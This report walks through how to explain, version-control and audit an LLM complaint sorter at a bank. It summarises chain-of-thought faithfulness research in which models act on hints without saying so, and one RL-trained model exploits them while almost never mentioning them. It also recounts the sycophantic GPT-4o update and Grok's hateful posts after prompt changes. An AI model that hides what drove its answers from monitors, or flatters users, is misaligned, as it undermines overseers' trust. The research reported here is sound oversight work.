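A model may answer from memory even when its prompt contains the answer. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested for this by replacing a fact, usually a date, with a false one throughout the passages in a model's prompt. If the model still gave the original fact, it was answering from memory. Across six models, this happened in 1.2% to 15.7% of cases. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these answers still cited a passage.

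Abbas and colleagues then tested whether removal scores could identify answers that came from memory. Given one answer from memory and one from the passages, removing passages one at a time told them apart 54% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The exact rates of answering from memory don't mean much, because the models were fairly old, had at most 15 billion weights, and answered from memory more often when the false date was further from the true one. The weakness of the removal scores seems more general, because a passage can raise the probability of an answer the model would have given anyway.

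Replacing text is often more informative than deleting it. The bank could put Service first in its priority rule and rerun the complaint that mentions both an unauthorised payment and a long wait. If the answer is still Fraud, the model is probably relying on the ordinary meaning of the words rather than the bank's rule.

### Copying an example or combining the instructions

A sorter can also reach the right queue by copying the answer from the most similar example. On ordinary complaints, this usually gives the same result as applying the rules, so you can't tell from accuracy which method it used. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test in which the two methods give different answers.

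Each prompt defines word endings in a made-up language. In one, "small" adds *-il*, "big" adds *-or*, "one" adds *-um* and "many" adds *-nak*. The prompt shows three of the four combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and asks for "big many wug". Combining the definitions gives *wug-or-nak*. Copying the ending of the closest example gives *wug-or-um*. The researchers measured

$$P(\text{copy}) = \frac{p_{\text{copied}}}{p_{\text{copied}} + p_{\text{correct}}}$$

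They tested 17 models. Six gave the copied answer at least 70% of this probability, eight gave it at most 30%, and three were in between. Here are some of the results:

| Model | P(copy) | Correct form ranked first of four |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 0.80 | 7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.73 | 12% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.58 | 11% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.21 | 69% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.09 | 86% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 100% |

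Size doesn't explain the difference, since Pythia 12B copies and the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B combines.

Yang and colleagues also blocked models from using particular words when answering, while leaving those words in the prompt. In Pythia 2.8B, blocking the closest example's ending changed the odds from about 8 to 1 in favor of the copied answer to about 13 to 1 in favor of the correct one. In Qwen3 8B, blocking the word "many" made the copied answer more likely than the correct one. These are direct tests of what controlled the answer, but they cover only one artificial task and no model larger than 13 billion weights.

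The bank can build its own version of this test without access to the model's weights. One of the examples in its prompt is "My rent transfer arrived late and the branch was rude about it", labelled Payments. A test complaint could be "The branch was rude when I asked how to set up a rent transfer", which belongs in Service because no payment went wrong. If the sorter sends several complaints like this to Payments, it is probably copying the nearest example, whatever the instructions contain.

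### The model's own reasons

Asking the model why it chose a particular queue takes little effort, but if it answers first and explains afterwards, the explanation can't have produced the answer. Reasoning models write before they answer, so their text can affect the result, but it can still leave out factors that influenced the answer.

Researchers test whether a model's explanation reveals what influenced its answer by adding a hint to the prompt. They ask a question with and without the hint, keep the cases where the answer changes to the hinted one, and count how many explanations mention the hint. Turpin and colleagues established this approach in 2023. In one experiment, they arranged a prompt's examples so that the position of the right answers followed a pattern. The pattern changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention it in their explanations.

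Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. A model that learned to exploit such hints through reinforcement learning mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Even so, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models disclosed hints significantly more often than other models.

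Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and got higher rates, from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. The choice of judge matters too. One way of classifying the explanations gave an overall rate of 69.7%, and another gave 82.6% for the same cases. The type of hint made a large difference:

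| Hint | Explanations that mention it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question contains the answer | 69.9% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The top row should worry the bank most. If a complaint's record includes the queue it went to last time, the sorter may choose a queue on that basis but give a different reason for its choice.

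Young also found, using a rough keyword count, that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The full reasoning, if the bank can get it, is therefore a much better guide to why the model gave its answer than a short explanation addressed to the customer.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, gave 11 models, including leading commercial ones, science questions they could normally answer, with a hint pointing to a wrong option. They counted how often a model took the hint without mentioning it, then subtracted how often it chose that option with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open-weight models to 38 for GPT-5.5. When working out the hint required a calculation, the difference fell to 5 points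 for GPT-5.5 and close to zero for most of the others.

The proposed explanation is that a model has to write out a hard calculation, where a reader can find it, but can do an easy step without writing it down. The models may also have been less likely to follow a hint once they had to work it out, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. This is a problem for complaint sorting, because choosing between four queues is easy and rarely needs written working, so the real reason need not appear in the text.

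The source of a piece of information can also affect whether a model's reasoning shows how it shaped the answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models clues about a user's preferences, such as political views. They checked whether the reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the clue. For all 15 models, the reasoning included this decision less often when the clue came through a tool instead of the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. It was also less common when the models had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap.

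The bank can run the same kind of test before it shows explanations to anyone. For example, it could add "previously sorted to Lending" to 200 complaints. If 40 answers changed to Lending and only 14 of those 40 explanations mentioned the note, the mention rate would be 35%. The bank should also rerun the original complaints, because some answers might change even without the note. A model's stated reasons can still suggest what to test, but a removal test is better evidence that a reason is true.

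### What happens inside the model

Tracing how the weights produced an answer requires examining the model's internal computations. The model is usually a transformer, which processes text through many layers. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

The best-understood mechanism for in-context learning is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text that has already mentioned Michael Jordan and now contains "Michael" again. A head in an early layer adds a record of the previous token to each token, so "Jordan" is marked as following "Michael". A head in a later layer matches the new "Michael" to that record and raises the probability that "Jordan" comes next.

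In the bank's prompt, an induction head could match the final "Queue:" to the earlier ones and raise the probability of the names that followed them. That would explain why the model answers with a queue name, and perhaps why it rarely chooses a queue that no example uses, but not why it chooses Fraud over Payments.

Experiments confirm that models, at least small ones, rely on these induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) disabled all of them in three models on an artificial task. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, while the one with 3 billion got much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. But the mechanism also involves other components. In eight small models, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that disabling another component in the same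 layer did at least as much damage as disabling the top induction head.

Other accounts describe in-context learning more broadly:

- **Task vectors.** The model condenses the examples into a set of internal numbers that represents the task. Researchers can copy these numbers into a run without examples and often get the model to do the task there too.
- **Bayesian inference.** The model weighs up which task the prompt describes, as in Tong and colleagues' odds formula.
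- **Gradient descent.** The model does something like a small training step while it reads, without changing its stored weights.

The gradient-descent account is precise in simplified transformers that predict numbers. One training step of size $\eta$, starting from a prediction of zero, gives the new case $x$ the prediction

$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i \,(x_i \cdot x)$$

The product $x_i \cdot x$ measures how similar example $i$ is to the new case, and an attention head can compute the same sum. If large models worked exactly this way, each example would contribute separately, and removing examples one at a time would measure those contributions accurately. Overlapping examples and word pairs like "never fails" suggest that large models don't work exactly this way.

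These accounts are compatible, since the Bayesian one describes what the model computes and the others describe how it might do so. None is detailed enough to trace one complaint through a large commercial model. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derive how induction heads form, but only for a modified two-layer transformer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models, where, according to *Mechanistic Indicators*, the evidence is mainly behavioural. Even in moderately sized models, Yang and colleagues found no five heads that accounted for most of the effect of blocking a word. Customers of a commercial service can't attempt any of this, because they don't have the weights.

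### Tracing a fine-tuned answer to its training data

A fine-tuned sorter's closest equivalent to a prompt is its training file. Anyone at the bank can read the file's 1,000 labelled complaints, but no line states that Fraud takes priority, so a reader has to infer that rule from the labels. A many-shot prompt made of the same 1,000 complaints has the same problem unless it also includes written instructions.

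To find out which complaints in the training file influenced an answer, the bank has to remove them one at a time and retrain the model each time. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls this "typically computationally infeasible", but the bank's dataset is small enough to make it feasible, though expensive. At $11 per training run, removing each complaint in turn costs about $11,000 (illustrative). The bank would also need several runs per complaint, because a new random seed can change an answer as much as removing one complaint does. It could then use the same models to explain every later answer, whereas a prompted sorter needs new removal tests each time.

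Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. Let $f$ be the quantity to explain, such as the probability of Fraud, and $\ell_i$ the loss on training complaint $i$. The change in $f$ from including that complaint is roughly

$$f(\theta^*) - f(\theta^*_{-i}) \approx -\frac{1}{N} \, \nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1} \, \nabla \ell_i(\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta^*_{-i}$ stands for the weights after training without complaint $i$. The two gradients, marked $\nabla$, measure how $f$ and the loss respond to small changes in the weights. A complaint scores highly if lowering its loss also raises $f$. $H$ records how the slope of the average loss changes as the weights move. Even for the 98,000 trained numbers in the earlier LoRA example, it has about 9.6 billion entries. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists the usual shortcuts, which include approximating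 $H$, compressing the gradients and following the model through its training.

The estimates have errors that better computing won't remove. The formula assumes a loss with a single smooth minimum, which neural networks don't have. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), it therefore approximates something other than the effect of retraining. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting the data. A high score also doesn't identify the feature that mattered. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that a training text may score highly because of something that tends to occur alongside the feature of interest. For example, a fraud complaint in a bank's training data might score highly because it names the same branch as the input, rather than because it describes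 fraud.

Retraining without a whole group of complaints is a more practical test. If the bank suspects that the sorter has learned to associate one branch's name with Payments, it can remove all of that branch's complaints, retrain with a few seeds and compare the answers. At the same price, this costs tens of dollars, and removing a group is more likely than removing a single complaint to change the answers by more than the noise.

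| What someone wants to know | Prompted sorter | Fine-tuned sorter | Easier to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bank told the model | read the instructions and examples | infer the rules from 1,000 labels | prompting, if the prompt is short |
| Which words in the complaint mattered | change the complaint and rerun | change the complaint and rerun | about equal |
| Which instructions or examples mattered | change the prompt and rerun | retrain, or use rough estimates | prompting, by a wide margin |
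| How the weights produced the answer | partial accounts, mostly from small models | the same accounts, plus a comparison of the weights before and after training | neither |

Fine-tuning might have a small advantage in the last row for a bank with an open-weight model, because Gröger and colleagues found that LoRA's effect varies less across inputs than the effect of examples in a prompt. But that finding describes the overall effect of training, and a customer wants to know about one complaint.

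Combining fine-tuning with examples in the prompt makes an answer harder to explain. Removing an example from a fine-tuned sorter's prompt may have no effect because training has already taught the sorter the same thing. The bank would have to run the removal test on both the original model and the tuned one to find out whether the example or the training was responsible.

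## Keeping behaviour stable when the prompt or the model changes

An explanation of one of the sorter's answers applies only to the version that gave that answer. The bank may later edit the prompt, retrain the weights or change a setting, and the provider may replace the model. Any of these changes can send the same kinds of complaint to different queues, so the bank needs change control, a routine for testing and approving changes and undoing bad ones.

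### Editing the prompt

In a few seconds, anyone with access to the prompt can change how the bank sorts 10,000 complaints a day. Suppose a manager finds insurance disputes filed under Service and adds the line "Complaints about insurance go to Lending". That probably corrects how those disputes are sorted. But if a customer reports that someone took out an insurance policy in her name, the new line conflicts with the rule that puts Fraud first. The manager can't tell from reading the prompt which instruction the model will follow.

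Developers often leave little record of changes to their prompts. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects. Developers mentioned only 21.9% of the changes in the notes they attach to each new version of their code, and some notes were as vague as "Tweak prompts". Some edits made a prompt contradict itself, and others didn't have the intended effect on the model's answers.

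A prompt edit can lower quality even after careful testing. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, limiting final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that several weeks of internal tests had found no problem. After users complained about quality, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the line four days after release. It now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to that prompt and releases riskier changes gradually.

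Two of the three faults behind those complaints were a lower default for how long the model reasons and a bug that deleted its earlier reasoning. Neither involved the prompt's wording, so settings need the same control as text. Kaplan (2026) reports in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that a small reasoning model, fine-tuned on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful, behaved like one trained on correct advice alone. With reasoning switched off, the same model behaved worse the more harmful advice its training had contained. If the bank turns reasoning off to save money, it should test the sorter again.

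A workable routine for the bank might be:

1. Store the prompt, the examples, the model's name, the settings and the code that assembles the prompt together, under one version number.
2. Write down the reason for each change and the complaints it should affect.
3. Run the old and new versions on the same complaints.
4. Have a second person read the answers that changed and approve or reject the new version.
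5. Use the new version for a small share of complaints before using it for all of them.
6. Keep the old version ready to restore.

The same steps work for a fine-tuned sorter, with the training file and the trained weights added to the stored version. Retraining takes longer than editing a sentence and fewer people can do it, so casual changes are less likely. But a reviewer can't read the difference between two sets of weights the way they can with two prompts. Relabelling 20 insurance complaints and retraining could change answers about mortgages, so the tuned sorter needs at least as broad a test as the prompted one.

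### The Grok incidents of 2025

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In May and July 2025, changes to its instructions caused two public failures, and xAI published an account of each.

On May 14, someone made what xAI called an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok gave it in unrelated conversations. According to VentureBeat, a user who asked why enterprise software is hard to replace might receive an unsolicited message about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim with little evidence behind it. xAI said the change had bypassed its review process for prompts. It promised to add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its system prompts on GitHub.

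xAI should have introduced those checks after a similar failure in February. Fortune (2025) reported that users had found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed it, and Igor Babuschkin of xAI said that the system was "working as it should" and that the employee responsible hadn't asked anyone for confirmation. Three months later, someone could still change the prompt without review.

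The July failure came from the code that prepares the text Grok receives. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, xAI updated this code, and the update added a set of outdated instructions. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and praised extremist views from other users' posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X. xAI then tested the effect of removing instructions and blamed three lines, which the programmer Willison (2025) reproduces. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The other two told it to reflect the tone of the post and to reply "just like a human". In a hateful thread, these instructions led Grok to add more hate. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so a reviewer could easily have approved them.

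xAI deleted the old instructions and promised further tests before release, more monitoring and publication of the new prompt.

Publishing Grok's prompt did help outsiders notice changes. By July 8, users were objecting to a new instruction to assume that media viewpoints are biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*). Another public line, added over the July 4 weekend, told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). A week later, xAI corrected the newer Grok 4, which had been searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own, and Willison (2025) could link to the exact lines xAI had added to the prompt.

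But publishing the prompt didn't prevent the July failure, and the public copy was incomplete. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, notes that the published history lacked the line about offending people. xAI updated that history by hand, so it could differ from what Grok received. An outsider who relied on it would probably have blamed the line about politically incorrect claims. That line may also have contributed, since xAI removed it from Grok 3's prompt after the antisemitic posts. However, The Decoder found a similar permission in Grok 4's prompt.

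The bank should review and test the complete text that the model receives, including anything the bank's software adds. If a web form starts adding "This customer has complained before" to each complaint, the prompt has changed even though nobody has edited the prompt file.

### When the provider changes the model

A bank that never changes its prompt can still get different answers if the provider updates the model. The best-known evidence is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed each test.

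| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime | 84.0 | 51.1 |
| Writing code that runs exactly as delivered | 52.0 | 10.0 |
| The same code with any surrounding text removed | 52.0 | 70.0 |
| Putting an answer in square brackets as instructed | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| Medical exam questions | 86.6 | 82.4 |
| Questions that need several documents | 1.2 | 37.8 |

The June version wrote better code but put formatting marks around it, which stopped the code from running. It also put its answers in brackets but capitalised the first letter, so the answers failed the test.

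*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argues that results like these show a change in behaviour (what a model does with a particular prompt), not a loss of capability (what it is able to do). The first version of the study used only prime numbers, and accuracy on them apparently fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The essay's own test on 500 numbers that were not prime found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime", so neither was really checking whether the numbers were prime.

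The figures in the table come from a revised version of the study with equal numbers of primes and non-primes. Always guessing "prime" would have scored about 50%, but the March version scored 84%. The essay's result probably differs because its test excluded every number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues included easy non-primes such as 16,450. Still, the revised results support the essay's broader point. The June version no longer followed the instruction to work step by step, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. When the researchers asked for only a yes or no, the gap between the versions was much smaller, at 59.6% against 51.0%.

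A change in behaviour can be a problem for the bank by itself. If a new version answers "FRAUD" and the bank's software accepts only "Fraud", the software won't process the complaint. The share of answers that change can also be larger than the change in accuracy. On the medical exam, accuracy fell by about 4 points, but 12.2% of the answers changed.

More recent models also change while keeping the same name. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and Kaplan reports that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the tests.

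A provider's own tests don't always catch the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the results of its tests and a trial with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Prompts can be changed quickly, which makes editing them risky but is useful in an emergency. OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the harm on the same night it recognised the problem, while restoring the previous model took about another 24 hours.

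### Snapshots and retirement dates

Calling a model snapshot by its dated name protects the bank from silent updates, because a provider can redirect a general name to a newer model. For example, OpenAI's general name "gpt-4-turbo-preview" pointed to the snapshot "gpt-4-0125-preview". A snapshot's output can still vary when the same prompt is rerun, and the snapshot is available only until the provider retires it.

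Fine-tuned models retire with the models they were built on. These are some of the dates in the schedule from OpenAI and an earlier version of it, OpenAI's *Deprecations*:

| Model and its tuned versions | Notice | Shutdown | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 | GPT-5.4 nano, for tuned versions |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |
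| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |

GPT-4.1 shuts down eight days after OpenAI stops accepting new training jobs, so an existing customer who fine-tuned it on January 5 could use the result for only nine days. OpenAI gave customers three months' notice of the shutdown, although it promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable.

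The replacements may not last long either. GPT-5.4 nano, the suggested replacement for a tuned GPT-4.1 nano, shuts down on April 1, 2027, so a customer who switched to it in October has to move again within six months. Other providers can give less warning. xAI retired eight models on May 15, 2026, and Willison quotes a customer who complained of less than two weeks' notice.

Before the November 30 closure of its stored-prompt feature, OpenAI told customers to move their stored prompts into their own application code. This should improve change control because prompts can then go through the same review as code. OpenAI also made existing tests in Evals, its testing tool, read-only on October 31, which was less helpful because customers had learned about two weeks earlier that they had to replace GPT-4.1. A bank should keep its test cases and results in a system that no model provider can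 shut down.

A bank that has downloaded an open-weight model can choose when to upgrade, whether it prompts the model or tunes it, because no provider can force it to retire the model. It still has to control updates to the server software that runs the model, because they can change some answers.

### Moving to a new model

The bank can send its prompt to a replacement model the same day, but it would have to repeat any fine-tuning because tuned weights don't transfer. LoRA's added matrices $BA$, for example, are corrections to one particular $W_0$ and don't fit another model's weights. The bank can reuse the 1,000 labelled complaints for the new training if it has kept the file.

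Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, measured how much work it takes to switch models by examining thousands of changes that developers made to public code when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired one. The median change added 6 lines in applications that used only prompts and 693 in those with fine-tuning. The second figure comes from 62 cases and probably overstates the work that fine-tuning itself adds, because those applications may be more complicated in other ways. Line counts also leave out the work of testing. Only 4.5% of developers' notes mentioned an evaluation or a set of regression tests.

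Kim estimates that 82% of the moves came after the old model had shut down. This figure doesn't measure how many applications broke, because only 40% of these late moves were clearly repairs to a working service. Longer notice seems to help. When Anthropic retired models with 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of moves were late, compared with 13% when OpenAI closed an interface after a year's notice. But the OpenAI closure also required developers to rewrite code, which may have encouraged them to plan ahead.

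Some failures were hard to notice. When one application's model became unavailable, its error handling identified every dog as a golden retriever. A complaint sorter that defaults to the Service queue when it can't read the model's answer would fail in the same way. The bank should have the software raise an alarm when a request fails, and watch for sudden changes in the share of complaints going to each queue. Old settings can also stop working with a replacement model, including a temperature other than the default, so the bank may lose the option of using a temperature of zero.

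Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Migration*, tested prompts from their own company, Tursio, whose software turns questions into database searches. The prompts, written for GPT-4-32k, passed all of Tursio's tests on that model, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and did not fill in what the prompts left unsaid. For example, it often failed to sort results by date when a question asked about a trend "over time". After the team rewrote the prompts with explicit rules, they passed every test on GPT-4.1.

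These percentages are weak evidence of how the prompts would do on new questions, since the team had developed the old prompts against the same tests and revised the new ones after studying the failures. Tripathi and colleagues recognise the limits of such tests and built a second set of 110 questions from customers' real use, including deliberately indirect ones. They now run this set on each new model before the ordinary tests, and extend it whenever an ordinary test fails.

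### A regression test on 200 complaints

A regression test compares the old and new versions on the same cases to find out whether a change has made anything worse. Suppose the bank tries its prompt on a replacement model, using the 200 complaints it has kept for testing (illustrative figures):

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 168 | 12 |
| Old model wrong | 6 | 14 |

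Accuracy falls from 90% to 87%.

The 182 complaints in the other two cells provide no evidence about which model is better, because both models were right or both were wrong. The exact McNemar test therefore uses only the 18 that changed. If the models were equally accurate, each of those 18 would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6, in either direction, is

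$$p = 2 \sum_{j=12}^{18} \binom{18}{j} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{18} = 2 \times \frac{31{,}180}{262{,}144} \approx 0.24$$

So two equally good models would produce a result like this about one time in four, which is far too often to conclude that the new model is worse or to rule out a real change. The approximate 95% margin of error on the 3-point drop is 4 points either way, so the data are compatible with anything from a 7-point loss to a 1-point gain.

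To find out how many complaints would settle the question, let $d$ be the share whose correctness changes, here 0.09, and $\delta$ the difference in accuracy, here 0.03. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold, the number needed is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2} \approx 780$$

The exact test is slightly stricter, so the bank should plan on a little over 800 complaints, or nearly 1,100 for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 1-point difference with the same share of changes would take more than 7,000 complaints.

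The bank can compare the old and new models without labelling every complaint. It can run both on 800 or so recent, unlabelled complaints and have staff label only those where the two answers differ, perhaps 80 or 90. Staff shouldn't know which model gave which answer. The bank should also run the old model twice on the same complaints, because some of the differences may come from variation between runs. This method measures the difference between the models, but the bank still needs a fully labelled set to measure the accuracy of either.

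Until it has those results, the right decision depends on why the bank is making the change. If the change is an optional edit, an apparent 3-point loss is a good reason to keep the old prompt. If the old model is about to shut down, the bank has to switch models, and it can best start by examining the 12 new mistakes. If nine of them are disputes about insurance, for example, the new model probably applies one rule differently, and the bank can rewrite that rule and test it on fresh complaints.

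## Records that an auditor or regulator can check

Suppose a customer reports a card payment she never made, and the bank's sorter sends her complaint to Service instead of Fraud. Nobody blocks the card for a day, and she loses more money. Six months later, an ombudsman asks what happened. By then the bank may have edited the prompt several times and the provider may have retired the model, so the bank can answer only from the records it kept at the time.

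In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a bank whose mortgage assistant recommended a product that the bank's own underwriters later found unsuitable. To investigate, the bank must know which model version was live, which prompt template and settings it used, who approved them and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. In many organisations, that information is spread over configuration files, experiment logs and emails. Ojewale and colleagues propose a single chronological log of both technical events and human decisions.

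### A log entry for one complaint

Here is what the bank might have stored about the misdirected complaint, with shortened checksums. All the details are illustrative.

```
event: sort
event_id: 2026-11-18-004417
time: 2026-11-18 09:42:07 UTC
complaint_id: C-8812046
prompt_version: sorter-14
approved_by: J. Okafor, 2026-11-02, change request 311
assembly_code: commit a41f9c2
model_snapshot: example-model-2026-09-01
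settings: temperature 0, reasoning off, answers limited to the four queues
retrieved_text:
  source: Call centre guide, version 6, paragraph 3
  text: Complaints about time spent on hold go to Service.
assembled_prompt:
  Sort the complaint into one queue.
```

"Fraud" covers payments, accounts or loans that the customer did not
  authorise. "Payments" covers transfers, cards and direct debits that
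  failed or arrived late. "Lending" covers loans, mortgages, overdrafts
  and credit decisions. "Service" covers everything else, including
  waiting times and staff.

  If a complaint fits more than one queue, choose the one listed first.
  Answer with the name of the queue only.

  Guidance: Complaints about time spent on hold go to Service.

  Complaint: A card payment I never made left my account on Friday,
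  and I have been on hold about it all morning.
  Queue:
output: Service
previous_hash: 81c0...
hash: f27b...
```

The correction gets an entry of its own, because nobody should edit the first one:

```
event: correction
event_id: 2026-11-19-000102
time: 2026-11-19 10:15:40 UTC
corrects: 2026-11-18-004417
new_queue: Fraud
corrected_by: M. Lindqvist
reason: customer did not authorise the payment
previous_hash: 09ad...
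hash: 5e13...
```

The approved instructions put Fraud first, but the bank's software also added a sentence about hold times from another document. If the bank had stored only version 14 of the prompt, the ombudsman could not have found that sentence.

The entry doesn't prove that the added sentence caused the mistake. Ojewale and colleagues accept that an audit trail establishes the order of events, not their causes. Rerunning the prompt without that sentence could test whether it caused the mistake, if the model snapshot still exists.

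### The record for a fine-tuned sorter

If the bank had fine-tuned an open-weight model instead, most of the record would describe how it made the model:

```
event: model_release
model_id: tuned-sorter-5
base_weights: example-open-8b, checksum 3e90...
training_data: complaints-v3, 1,000 labelled complaints, checksum b71d...
data_approved_by: R. Haddad, 2026-10-12
training_code: commit 77d0b1e
software_and_hardware: package list 19, one graphics chip, type recorded
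training_settings: LoRA, 3 passes, learning rate 0.0002
seed: 11
weights_file: tuned-sorter-5, checksum c5a1...
test_report: 180 of 200 right, test set complaints-test-v2
approved_by: J. Okafor, 2026-10-20
```

A checksum is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different code, so a matching checksum is very strong evidence that the file is unchanged. Each sorted complaint still needs its own entry containing the complaint, the checksum of the weights, the settings and the answer.

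Software can generate most of these records. Ojewale and colleagues published a small Python library that attaches to a training script with a few lines of code and records the settings, seed and scores. Staff enter approvals separately in the same log.

### What each record can prove

The two records differ partly because one sorter is prompted and the other fine-tuned, and partly because one model runs on a provider's servers and the other on the bank's. It helps to separate the two choices:

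| Sorter | Can an outsider read the rules? | Can they confirm which model answered? | Can they rerun the decision later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, provider's servers | yes | only by trusting the provider | until the provider retires the snapshot |
| Prompted, bank's machines | yes | largely, from checksums and reruns | yes |
| Fine-tuned, provider's servers | only by inferring them from the labels | only by trusting the provider | until the provider retires the base model |
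| Fine-tuned, bank's machines | only by inferring them from the labels | largely, from checksums and reruns | yes |

An auditor can compare two prompts line by line, which isn't possible with two weights files. But the record is incomplete when the model is hosted, because the provider supplies the model's name, such as "example-model-2026-09-01", and the bank has nothing to check it against.

The bank can prove more if it keeps the model's weights on its own machines. A checksum proves that the file it holds today is the one it approved, but not that the server loaded that file on November 18. Rerunning old complaints can supply most of the missing evidence. If, for illustration, a different model would change the answers to 5% of complaints, its chance of reproducing all of 200 randomly chosen answers would be $0.95^{200}$, or about 1 in 28,500. This test works only if the bank has removed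 rerun variation from its server, since otherwise the right model could also fail.

Retraining from the stored data, code and seed is a weaker check. Small numerical differences can lead to different weights, so a mismatch wouldn't prove that the bank's record was false.

### Making the log hard to alter

A log kept by the organisation under investigation is only useful if outsiders can tell whether someone has changed it. Ojewale and colleagues use a hash chain, in which each entry's checksum also depends on the one before:

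$$h_n = H(e_n, h_{n-1})$$

Here $e_n$ is the content of entry $n$ and $H$ is the checksum function. If someone changes "Service" to "Fraud" in an old entry, an auditor who recalculates the chain will find that the entry's checksum no longer matches.

A plain chain of checksums can't detect someone cutting entries off the end, or someone with full control of the log changing an entry and recalculating every later checksum. The bank can guard against both by sending the latest checksum to an outside party, such as a timestamping service, each day, though no chain can reveal an event that the software never recorded.

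### Personal data in the log

The records take up little storage space. As an illustration, 10,000 complaints a day at 2 kilobytes per entry would take up about 7 gigabytes a year. Privacy is a harder problem, because the full prompt contains whatever the customer wrote, which may include account numbers, illnesses or debts. EU data-protection law requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, for no longer than they need it, while an auditor would like everything kept indefinitely.

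One solution is to keep the text in a separate store with tighter access and a deletion date, and put only its checksum and location in the permanent log. The bank can then delete a complaint without breaking the chain. But after deletion, the checksum can only confirm a copy that someone else still has, such as the customer's email. Checksums can also leak information. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and a computer can quickly compare the checksum of each one with the logged checksum, so the bank should include a secret key in the calculation.

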